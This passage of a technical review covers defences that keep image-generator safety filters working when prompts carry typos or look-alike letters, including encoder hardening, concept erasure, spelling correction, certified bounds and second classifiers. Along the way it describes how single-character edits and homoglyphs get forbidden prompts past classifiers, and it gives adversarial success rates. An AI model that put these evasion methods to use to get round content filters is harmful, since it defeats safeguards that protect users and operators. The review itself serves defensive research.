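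Some classifiers will adapt to the new encoder more easily than others. SafeGuider reads the end-of-text vector, from which CLIP computes the pooled embedding that LEAF keeps close to its original value. InGuard averages the token vectors, and AEIOU uses values from inside the encoder. LEAF's objective does not directly constrain either of these, so the classifier heads of InGuard and AEIOU are more likely to need retraining.

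### Teaching the encoder to ignore look-alike letters

Struppek and colleagues had already retrained CLIP's text encoder in 2022 for a narrower purpose. They wanted it to treat five homoglyphs of the letter "o", from other scripts, like the Latin letter. Their loss also compares a trainable copy f with the fixed original f₀:

loss = −average of cos(f₀(x), f(x)) − Σ average of cos(f₀(x), f(x with h))

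The first average preserves the embeddings of ordinary prompts. The sum runs over the five homoglyphs h, and each average in it uses prompts in which h has replaced one Latin "o". The program draws these prompts at random and does not search for the most damaging position. Training took 500 steps, each with 128 ordinary prompts and 128 prompts for each homoglyph.

The new encoder removed almost all of the cultural bias that these letters had caused in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, though a small effect remained in some cases. Picture quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and is better when lower, rose from 17.05 to 17.22.

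This method works well for a known list of characters, but there is no assurance that it works for others. LEAF covers more positions and characters, but the edits that Abad Rocamora and colleagues show use only ordinary keyboard characters. An operator would need to test LEAF on homoglyphs separately or add them to the characters used in its search.

### Removing unsafe concepts from the encoder

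Other methods retrain the encoder so that forbidden prompts stop producing forbidden pictures. These methods deliberately change the meaning of some embeddings, whereas LEAF tries to preserve it. An operator can easily confuse the two approaches because both produce a "robust" text encoder.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn. Each training step searches for a change to the prompt that makes an erased concept reappear, then adjusts the encoder to remove the concept again. A second term in the training loss penalises changes in the image network's predictions for 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" an object. Unlike LEAF, AdvUnlearn therefore requires the image network during training. At 79 seconds per step, the full 1,000 steps would take about 22 hours.

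The harmless prompts were needed to preserve image quality. When the team erased sexual content by retraining the text encoder without them, the success rate of an adversarial search fell from 100% to 3.5%, but FID worsened from 16.7 to 59.1. With them, AdvUnlearn had a success rate of 21.1% and an FID of 19.3. The team chose to retrain the text encoder because applying AdvUnlearn to the image network instead left a success rate of 64.8%.

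AdvUnlearn also worked on harmless concepts. After the team erased Van Gogh's painting style, a search for prompts that restored it succeeded in 2% of cases, and FID was 17.0. A search that changed embeddings directly still succeeded in 28%, so the image network evidently kept some ability to produce the style.

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones. For each unsafe embedding, their method, DES, picks the least similar safe embedding s and calculates a target

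t = s − 200 × n / ‖n‖

where n is the embedding of a word for the unwanted concept. If the concept were volcanoes, the target for a volcano prompt might be the embedding of a quiet kitchen, moved further away from "volcano". Training combines three losses:

loss = 0.3 × safe + 0.7 × (unsafe + neutral)

The unsafe loss moves the embedding of each forbidden prompt towards its target. The safe loss keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts near their original positions, but less strictly for prompts closer to the unwanted concept. The neutral loss moves the embedding of the concept word towards that of an empty prompt.

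DES does not run the image network during training. It took 90 seconds to train CLIP's text encoder on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from CoPro, the dataset built for Latent Guard. Ahn and Jung compared DES with the other retrained encoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four existing collections of adversarial prompts.

| Text encoder | Success rate of adversarial prompts | FID | Picture score |
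|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 78.04% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Safe-CLIP | 37.28% | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.44% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

DES was slightly better than AdvUnlearn at preventing unsafe pictures and followed ordinary captions more closely. Ahn and Jung developed one of the methods they compared. The table is good evidence about content suppression but weak evidence about typos, because none of the four prompt collections was limited to edits of one or two characters.

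The choice of target and loss affects what else changes in the encoder. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing unsafe concepts towards fixed safe targets damages the encoder's general knowledge. They instead redirect each concept to its closest safe alternative, the opposite of DES's choice. This recovers up to 8.0% in accuracy over earlier methods on tasks the encoder was not specifically trained for.

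*SafeText* (2025) found that how harmful a picture is depends mainly on the direction of the prompt's embedding, while picture quality for safe prompts depends on both direction and length. LEAF's squared distance controls both, but the cosine losses used by Struppek and colleagues and by DES control only direction, so an operator using them should check that retraining has not changed the embeddings' lengths much.

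Concept removal can conflict with a shared safety classifier. If DES gives a volcano prompt an embedding close to that of a kitchen prompt, a classifier head that uses that embedding has little basis for blocking the prompt. This does no harm as long as the generator also fails to draw the volcano, but that may depend on the image network. When Zhang and colleagues moved their encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5, the search for sexual content succeeded in 16% of cases. With DreamShaper, another generator that accepts the encoder, it succeeded in 61%. A classifier sharing that encoder might miss many of the same prompts.

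It may therefore be safer to give the generator an encoder with the concept removed and the classifier one hardened with LEAF. The classifier could then still recognise forbidden requests, while the generator would be less able to produce the requested images. This combination requires running two encoders, and neither Abad Rocamora and colleagues nor Ahn and Jung tested it.

### Limits and side effects of LEAF

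Hardening makes an embedding easier to turn back into text. For each of 100 COCO captions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues had a program start from random tokens and adjust them until their embedding matched the caption's. The recovered text contained an average of 34.4% of the caption's words with the original ViT-L/14 encoder and 46.4% with the hardened one. The word order was mostly wrong in both cases.

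The team presents this as a gain in interpretability, since it helps researchers examine what an embedding contains. It is also a privacy risk, because some services send embeddings between servers or store them for later audits, and anyone who obtains them could recover more of the users' prompts. Operators should protect stored embeddings as carefully as prompts.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only character edits on the text side, so the results don't show how the encoder handles a misleading synonym or an added word. They also trained and attacked the text and image encoders separately. Coordinated changes to a text and an image might still defeat a classifier that compares the two.

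Retraining also requires access to the encoder's weights. *DiSCO* (2026) objects to defences that optimise the text encoder because customers of a proprietary generator cannot apply them.

All the encoders hardened with LEAF belong to the CLIP family. Ahn and Jung used a different method, DES, to retrain FLUX.1's T5 encoder, and the average success rate of adversarial prompts on that generator fell from 56.4% to 8.9%. Large encoders can therefore be retrained for safety, but the experiment did not measure tolerance of typos or include the Mistral and Qwen language models that newer generators use.

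Training time would be a serious obstacle for those models. If search time grew in proportion to the encoder's size, LEAF's full schedule would take about nine months on one graphics card for FLUX.2 [dev]'s Mistral encoder, not counting the weight updates. An operator could shorten this by using many cards, fewer captions or a smaller ρ. Training on random typos would avoid the search, and for CLIP it gave more than half of LEAF's improvement.

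## Defences outside the encoder: cleaned input, proven bounds and a second classifier

An operator who cannot retrain the text encoder can still change what goes into it and what happens afterwards. Cleaning the prompt removes look-alike letters and many typos before the encoder runs. A certificate proves that no edit within a given distance changes a classifier's decision, so it covers edits that a search for attacks might miss. So far, certificates exist only for small classifiers or for a vote over thousands of runs. A second classifier can catch prompts that the first one misses, provided they don't both miss the same ones.

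### Look-alike letters

Unicode normalisation converts different codes for the same text into one standard form. NFKC, the best form for cleaning input, turns full-width letters and many decorative alphabets into plain letters. It leaves the Greek and Cyrillic letters that resemble a Latin A unchanged, because they belong to real alphabets. NFKC would therefore not have stopped Struppek and colleagues from generating images of Greek architecture by changing one letter in a prompt.

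Detecting those letters requires a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with its security standard, along with a procedure that reduces a text to a "skeleton". Texts with the same skeleton look alike. Skeletons are useful for comparing texts but make poor prompts. The table replaces "m" with "rn", for example, so "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern".

For text that goes on to an encoder, a safer rule changes a non-Latin letter to its Latin look-alike only when the rest of the word is Latin. This leaves Russian words unchanged but corrects a stray Cyrillic letter in "volcano". The rule also has to consider neighbouring words, because Struppek and colleagues changed the article "A", which has no other letters to check.

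Removing accents would deal with letters such as ọ, but it changes the meaning of words in many languages. Spanish "caña" (reed) would become "cana" (grey hair).

### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector looks for known words close to an unknown one. A simple corrector gives each candidate the score

P(word) × P(typo | word)

The first factor is how common the word is, and the second is how often people misspell it this way. "Lavva" is one edit from both "lava" and "larva". If "lava" is twice as common as "larva" and people double a letter five times as often as they mistype r as v, "lava" scores ten times as high. A corrector that learned its word frequencies from biology texts might choose "larva" instead.

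Correctors cause the most trouble with words they do not know. One without a list of cities might turn a lower-case "lyon" into "lion", and one without slang might turn "doggo" into "dingo". An English corrector will also damage prompts in other languages. An operator can limit these errors by adding lists of names and slang, detecting the language first, and showing users the corrected prompt so they can undo changes. A dictionary check cannot detect a typo that produces another real word, such as "form" for "from".

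Even mild cleaning can change a classifier's error rates a lot. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained prompt filters with and without a cleaning step that standardised capitals and removed numbers, punctuation and web addresses. The table gives results for two of their models on a mixed set of 1,433 prompts.

| Model | Cleaning | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
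| Small | None | 29.7% | 3.2% |
| Small | In use only | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Small | In training and use | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Medium | None | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Medium | In use only | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Medium | In training and use | 13.6% | 3.8% |

On another set of 600 prompts, cleaning the medium model's input only during use cut its false alarms from 52.2% to zero but raised its misses from 2.1% to 20.1%. The cleaning step did not correct spelling, so these figures don't measure protection against typos. They do show that an operator who adds a cleaning step has to retest the classifier and probably choose a new threshold.

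### Why the generator and classifier need the same text

Suppose a policy bans pictures of lava, and a spelling corrector wrongly changes a user's "lavva" to "larva". If only the classifier receives the corrected text, it will allow the prompt. The generator still receives "lavva" and may draw lava if its encoder recovers the intended word. If both receive "larva", the user gets a picture of an insect, which is a nuisance but doesn't break the policy.

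Cleaning only the generator's input is worse because the generator then receives a clear request for lava, while the classifier still receives the misspelled word. Hardening only the generator's encoder is worse for the same reason.

An operator should therefore clean the prompt once, before any other step, and pass the result to every component, which also keeps the saving from sharing an encoder. Any other step that rewrites the prompt, such as automatic prompt expansion, should also come before the safety check. Otherwise the classifier will check text that the generator never receives.

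### Robust encodings

A robust encoding replaces each word with a code that the word shares with its likely typos. The classifier receives only the codes, so a typo with the same code as the original word cannot affect its output. Unlike spelling correction, this method doesn't require working out which word the user meant.

This is difficult because different words can share a typo. "Lavva" could come from "lava" or "larva", so an encoding must give both words the same code to make every single-character typo harmless. "Llama" is two edits from "lava", so they also share a typo and need the same code. These links join a large part of the short words in English into one group, and a classifier that reads a single code for all of them learns almost nothing. A practical encoding splits this group into smaller ones, although some typos will then fall into a neighbouring group.

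Small groups also mean that exact testing takes little compute. If the typos of each word in a six-word prompt lead to at most two codes, the prompt has at most 2⁶ = 64 coded versions, even with a typo in every word, and a program can run the classifier on all of them.

Robust encodings do not suit existing generators. They can give "lava" and "llama" the same code, but an image generator must distinguish the two, and its encoder was trained on ordinary words. The method does suit a separate classifier trained on the codes. That classifier will raise false alarms when a harmless word shares a code with a forbidden one, so a ban on "lava" could also block "llama".

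### LipsLev: a limit on the change per edit

LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in their certification study, calculates a number G that limits how much one character edit can change a classifier's margin. Here the margin is the gap between the score of the winning category and that of another category. After k edits, the gap can have shrunk by at most k × G. The certified radius, the number of edits that provably cannot change the decision, is

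radius = ⌊margin / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two categories, the smallest result counts.

The classifier is a small convolutional network. It gives each character a vector, slides a window of five or ten characters along the text, adds up the window outputs and computes a score for each category. G is the product of three numbers:

- The largest change that one edit can make to the character vectors. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement swaps one vector for another.
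- The most that the convolution can amplify that change. One character falls into several windows, so this number is a sum over the positions in a window.
- The most that the final layer can turn the result into a difference between two scores.

If the three numbers are 0.5, 2 and 0.6, G is 0.6. A blocked prompt with a margin of 1.5 has a radius of ⌊1.5 / 0.6⌋ = ⌊2.5⌋ = 2, so every version within two edits is also blocked. A prompt with a margin of 0.5 has a radius of 0, so the method cannot guarantee that edited versions are blocked, although they may be.

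Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. On short movie reviews (SST-2), a normally trained network had 87.2% accuracy, but its G was 129 and LipsLev could not certify any reviews. The team therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, and LipsLev certified 7.2% of the reviews at one edit.

The next table gives the team's main results. For each collection, it shows the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Certified accuracy counts only texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

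| Texts | Unedited | One edit, exhaustive check | One edit, certified | Two edits, after a search | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News articles | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

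On AG-News, the classifier withstood every possible single edit for 62% of the articles, but LipsLev could prove this for only 39%. For two edits, the true share is between 13.93% and 46.47%, because the search may have missed damaging pairs of edits and the proof assumes the worst case at every layer. The Fake-News results are much better, but they come from only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, as with the exhaustive check, so short image prompts would probably be harder to certify than news articles.

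The proof takes one run of the network, about 0.01 seconds per AG-News article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. An operator could therefore calculate a radius for every incoming prompt. Edit distance is the same in both directions, so if a misspelled prompt has a radius of 2 and its correct spelling is at most two edits away, the correct spelling would get the same decision. The operator could send prompts with a radius of 0 to a slower check.

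### CERT-ED: a vote over shortened copies

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) certify a vote across many classifier runs instead of a single run. Their program makes many copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability d, and runs an ordinary classifier on each shortened copy. The most common category is the decision.

The proof depends on copies that the original and edited texts have in common. Suppose an edit replaces one word. Whenever the program deletes that word, both texts leave the same remainder. This happens with probability d for one replaced word and dʳ for r of them, so only the other 1 − dʳ of the copies can vote differently. At worst, the winner loses that share and the runner-up gains it. The decision is therefore safe if

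a − b > 2(1 − dʳ)

where a is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and b an upper bound on the runner-up's. Solving for r gives

radius = ⌊log_d((2 + b − a) / 2)⌋

Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of replaced, added and deleted words. Voting methods that cover only replacements, such as RanMASK, lose their guarantee if an attacker adds even one word. CERT-ED builds on a 2023 method for detecting malware, which covered all three kinds of edit but could sort inputs into only two categories.

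With d = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the condition becomes 0.9ʳ > 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59 and 0.9⁶ about 0.53, the radius is 5 words. Even a unanimous vote requires dʳ > 0.5, so the deletion rate limits the radius. Deleting half of the words cannot certify even one edit. The maximum radius is 3 when 80% of the words are deleted and 6 when 90% are.

The team used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the classifier and fine-tuned it on shortened texts.

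| Texts | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy, vote | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

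The vote loses much less accuracy than LipsLev, scoring 93% on AG-News compared with 75% for LipsLev's small network. But it uses 1,000 copies for each decision and another 4,000 for each radius, which took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds per text in total. Its guarantee also relies on a random sample and holds with 95% confidence, while LipsLev's proof is deterministic.

These radii are measured in words, but they also imply a guarantee for character edits. Most character edits change one word. An edit that adds or removes a space can split or join words, which counts as two word edits. A radius of 5 words therefore covers any two character edits, or any five if none adds or removes a space.

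This method works better on long texts than on image prompts. The photo captions in El Khader and colleagues' test set average 11 words, so a deletion rate of 80% would leave about two. In "a volcano above a quiet village", the word "volcano" would survive in only 20% of the copies. The other copies would contain no reason to block the prompt, so the vote would probably allow it even without a typo.

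A guarantee that changing one word won't change the decision makes sense for spam or news topics, where the evidence is spread over the text. But it conflicts with content policies, which often depend on a single word. Replacing "volcano" with "windmill", for example, should change the decision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with film reviews, where a single adjective can decide the sentiment.

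### Why large encoders remain uncertified

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why LipsLev doesn't extend to the transformers in current use. First, these models start with a tokenizer, and nobody has a useful limit on how much one character edit can change its output. Second, transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but have performed poorly on some character-level tasks. Third, self-attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, has no general upper limit on its sensitivity.

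*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews progress on that third problem. Standard self-attention has a limit only when its inputs stay within a fixed range, and the limit grows with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors. One published bound contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of positions, which comes to 6,006 per layer for CLIP's 77 positions. Later researchers have tightened the bound by a factor of roughly the square root of n.

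CLIP accepts a finite set of texts, so there must be a finite limit on how much the whole encoder can amplify a change, but that limit can be too large to be useful. If the proven limit for each of 12 layers were tenfold, the combined limit would be a trillionfold, and a classifier head with a normal margin would have a certified radius of 0 for every prompt.

Some researchers have changed the transformer to make such limits smaller. One design compares positions by distance instead of by a product of vectors, so its limit doesn't depend on the size of the input values, but it still grows with the text length n, at about √n × log n. LipsFormer replaces several standard parts with less sensitive ones, and JaSMin adds a penalty during training. None of these changes certifies an encoder already trained in the standard way.

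LipsLev is the only certificate for text that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, and they list large architectures such as transformers as an open challenge. Their review concentrates on bounds of this kind, so it is weaker evidence about progress in voting methods.

CERT-ED avoids the obstacle because it treats the classifier as a black box. In principle, an operator could apply its vote over shortened copies of the prompt to a shared encoder with a classifier head. Processing 5,000 copies would take about 2 seconds at the speed measured for a small CLIP model, but might take 11 minutes on FLUX.2 [dev]'s Mistral encoder. The proof would cover only the outcome of the vote. The generator would still use a single embedding of the full prompt, which a typo could move as far as before.

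### A second classifier with its own encoder

A second prompt classifier is easier to add than a certificate. The three DiffGuard models, for example, use neither CLIP's encoder nor its tokenizer. They are fine-tuned from the compact language models DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa and RoBERTa, which have 67, 82 and 125 million parameters. Training on about 250,000 prompts took 40 to 90 minutes. In the InGuard comparison, separate encoders were somewhat less accurate than the generator's own, but a second check can be useful even if it is weaker overall.

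Its value depends on how far its misses overlap with those of the first classifier. If both have the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + c × p(1 − p)

where c is the correlation between their misses. The table shows what this means for 1,000 misspelled forbidden prompts if each classifier misses 10% of them.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by each classifier | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
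| 0 (independent) | 100 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 37 |
| 1 (same prompts) | 100 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of prompts that get past both. Using unrelated models should lower the correlation, since evidence suggests that related models tend to err together, but it won't necessarily remove it. RoBERTa's tokenizer also builds tokens by merging smaller pieces, so a typo can split a word into unfamiliar fragments in both systems. Huang and colleagues found that an attack which alters characters within words cut ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on AG-News from 94.5% to 43.5%, compared with 56.9% when they used their voting defence. The attack wasn't limited to one or two edits, but the result shows that a separate encoder can be fragile too.

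An attacker who tries enough edits can get past two classifiers even if their errors are independent. Suppose a forbidden prompt has 1,100 possible single edits, and 1% of them get past each classifier. About 11 edits would then get past any one classifier. If the errors are independent, 0.01% of edits would get past both, an average of 0.11 per prompt, so about one prompt in ten would have at least one such edit. With two edits there are more than half a million versions to try, and at the same rates about 60 would get past both classifiers, though some of these would no longer produce the forbidden picture.

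A second classifier differs most from a subword encoder if it reads characters or bytes, because a typo then cannot change how it splits the text. In 2022, Google described a character-level design for its Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. An operator could reuse such a design more easily than the trained model, because image prompts call for different training data from rude comments. LipsLev's network is also character-level, but its accuracy on AG-News is 75%, against 95% for ordinary RoBERTa, so it is better suited to flagging doubtful prompts than to deciding alone.

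### Added false alarms

If either classifier can block a prompt, the pair can produce more false alarms than one classifier alone. Two classifiers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts will together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they flag the same prompts. Using different encoders therefore reduces the number of harmful prompts missed but increases false alarms.

Since most prompts are harmless, a second classifier can flag many more harmless prompts than forbidden ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are forbidden, and its first classifier misses 1,000 of these. A second classifier with independent errors and a 10% miss rate would catch 900 of them. With the 4.5% false-alarm rate of the medium DiffGuard model, it would also flag about 44,600 harmless prompts, or roughly 50 for each additional forbidden prompt caught.

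El Khader and colleagues deliberately accept more false alarms, weighting missed prompts at 0.7 and false alarms at 0.3 in their training objective. That may suit a classifier that works alone, but an operator using it as a second classifier could choose a higher threshold, or let it send prompts for closer inspection without blocking them.

### Checks on the finished image

A check on the finished image does not depend on the spelling of the prompt. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with 17 stored embeddings, each of which represents an unwanted concept. It blacks out the picture if, for any concept i,

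cos(image, conceptᵢ) > thresholdᵢ

Qu and colleagues count 20 concepts, probably because they include three in the released code that only make the other thresholds stricter. The checker runs an image encoder once, which takes little compute compared with the 60 noise predictions in a 30-step run.

An image classifier's errors come from features of the picture, such as an unusual style or a small object, so they should coincide less often with errors caused by spelling. They can still coincide when a request is borderline in both its words and its picture.

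The image classifier also has to cover the right content and catch enough of it. All 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker concern nudity. El Khader and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which the checker caught 52% of unsafe pictures and MultiHeaded, which covers five categories, caught 78%. If a prompt classifier let through 10% of forbidden requests and the generator drew all of them correctly, adding MultiHeaded would reduce the share of forbidden requests that produce a harmful picture from 10% to about 2.2%. This assumes that MultiHeaded catches pictures from misspelled prompts as often as others.

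Checking after generation takes more computation for video, because a classifier may have to examine many frames. El Khader and colleagues give this as one reason to filter prompts. When content is illegal even to produce, a check after generation comes too late, so the operator has to rely on the prompt classifiers.
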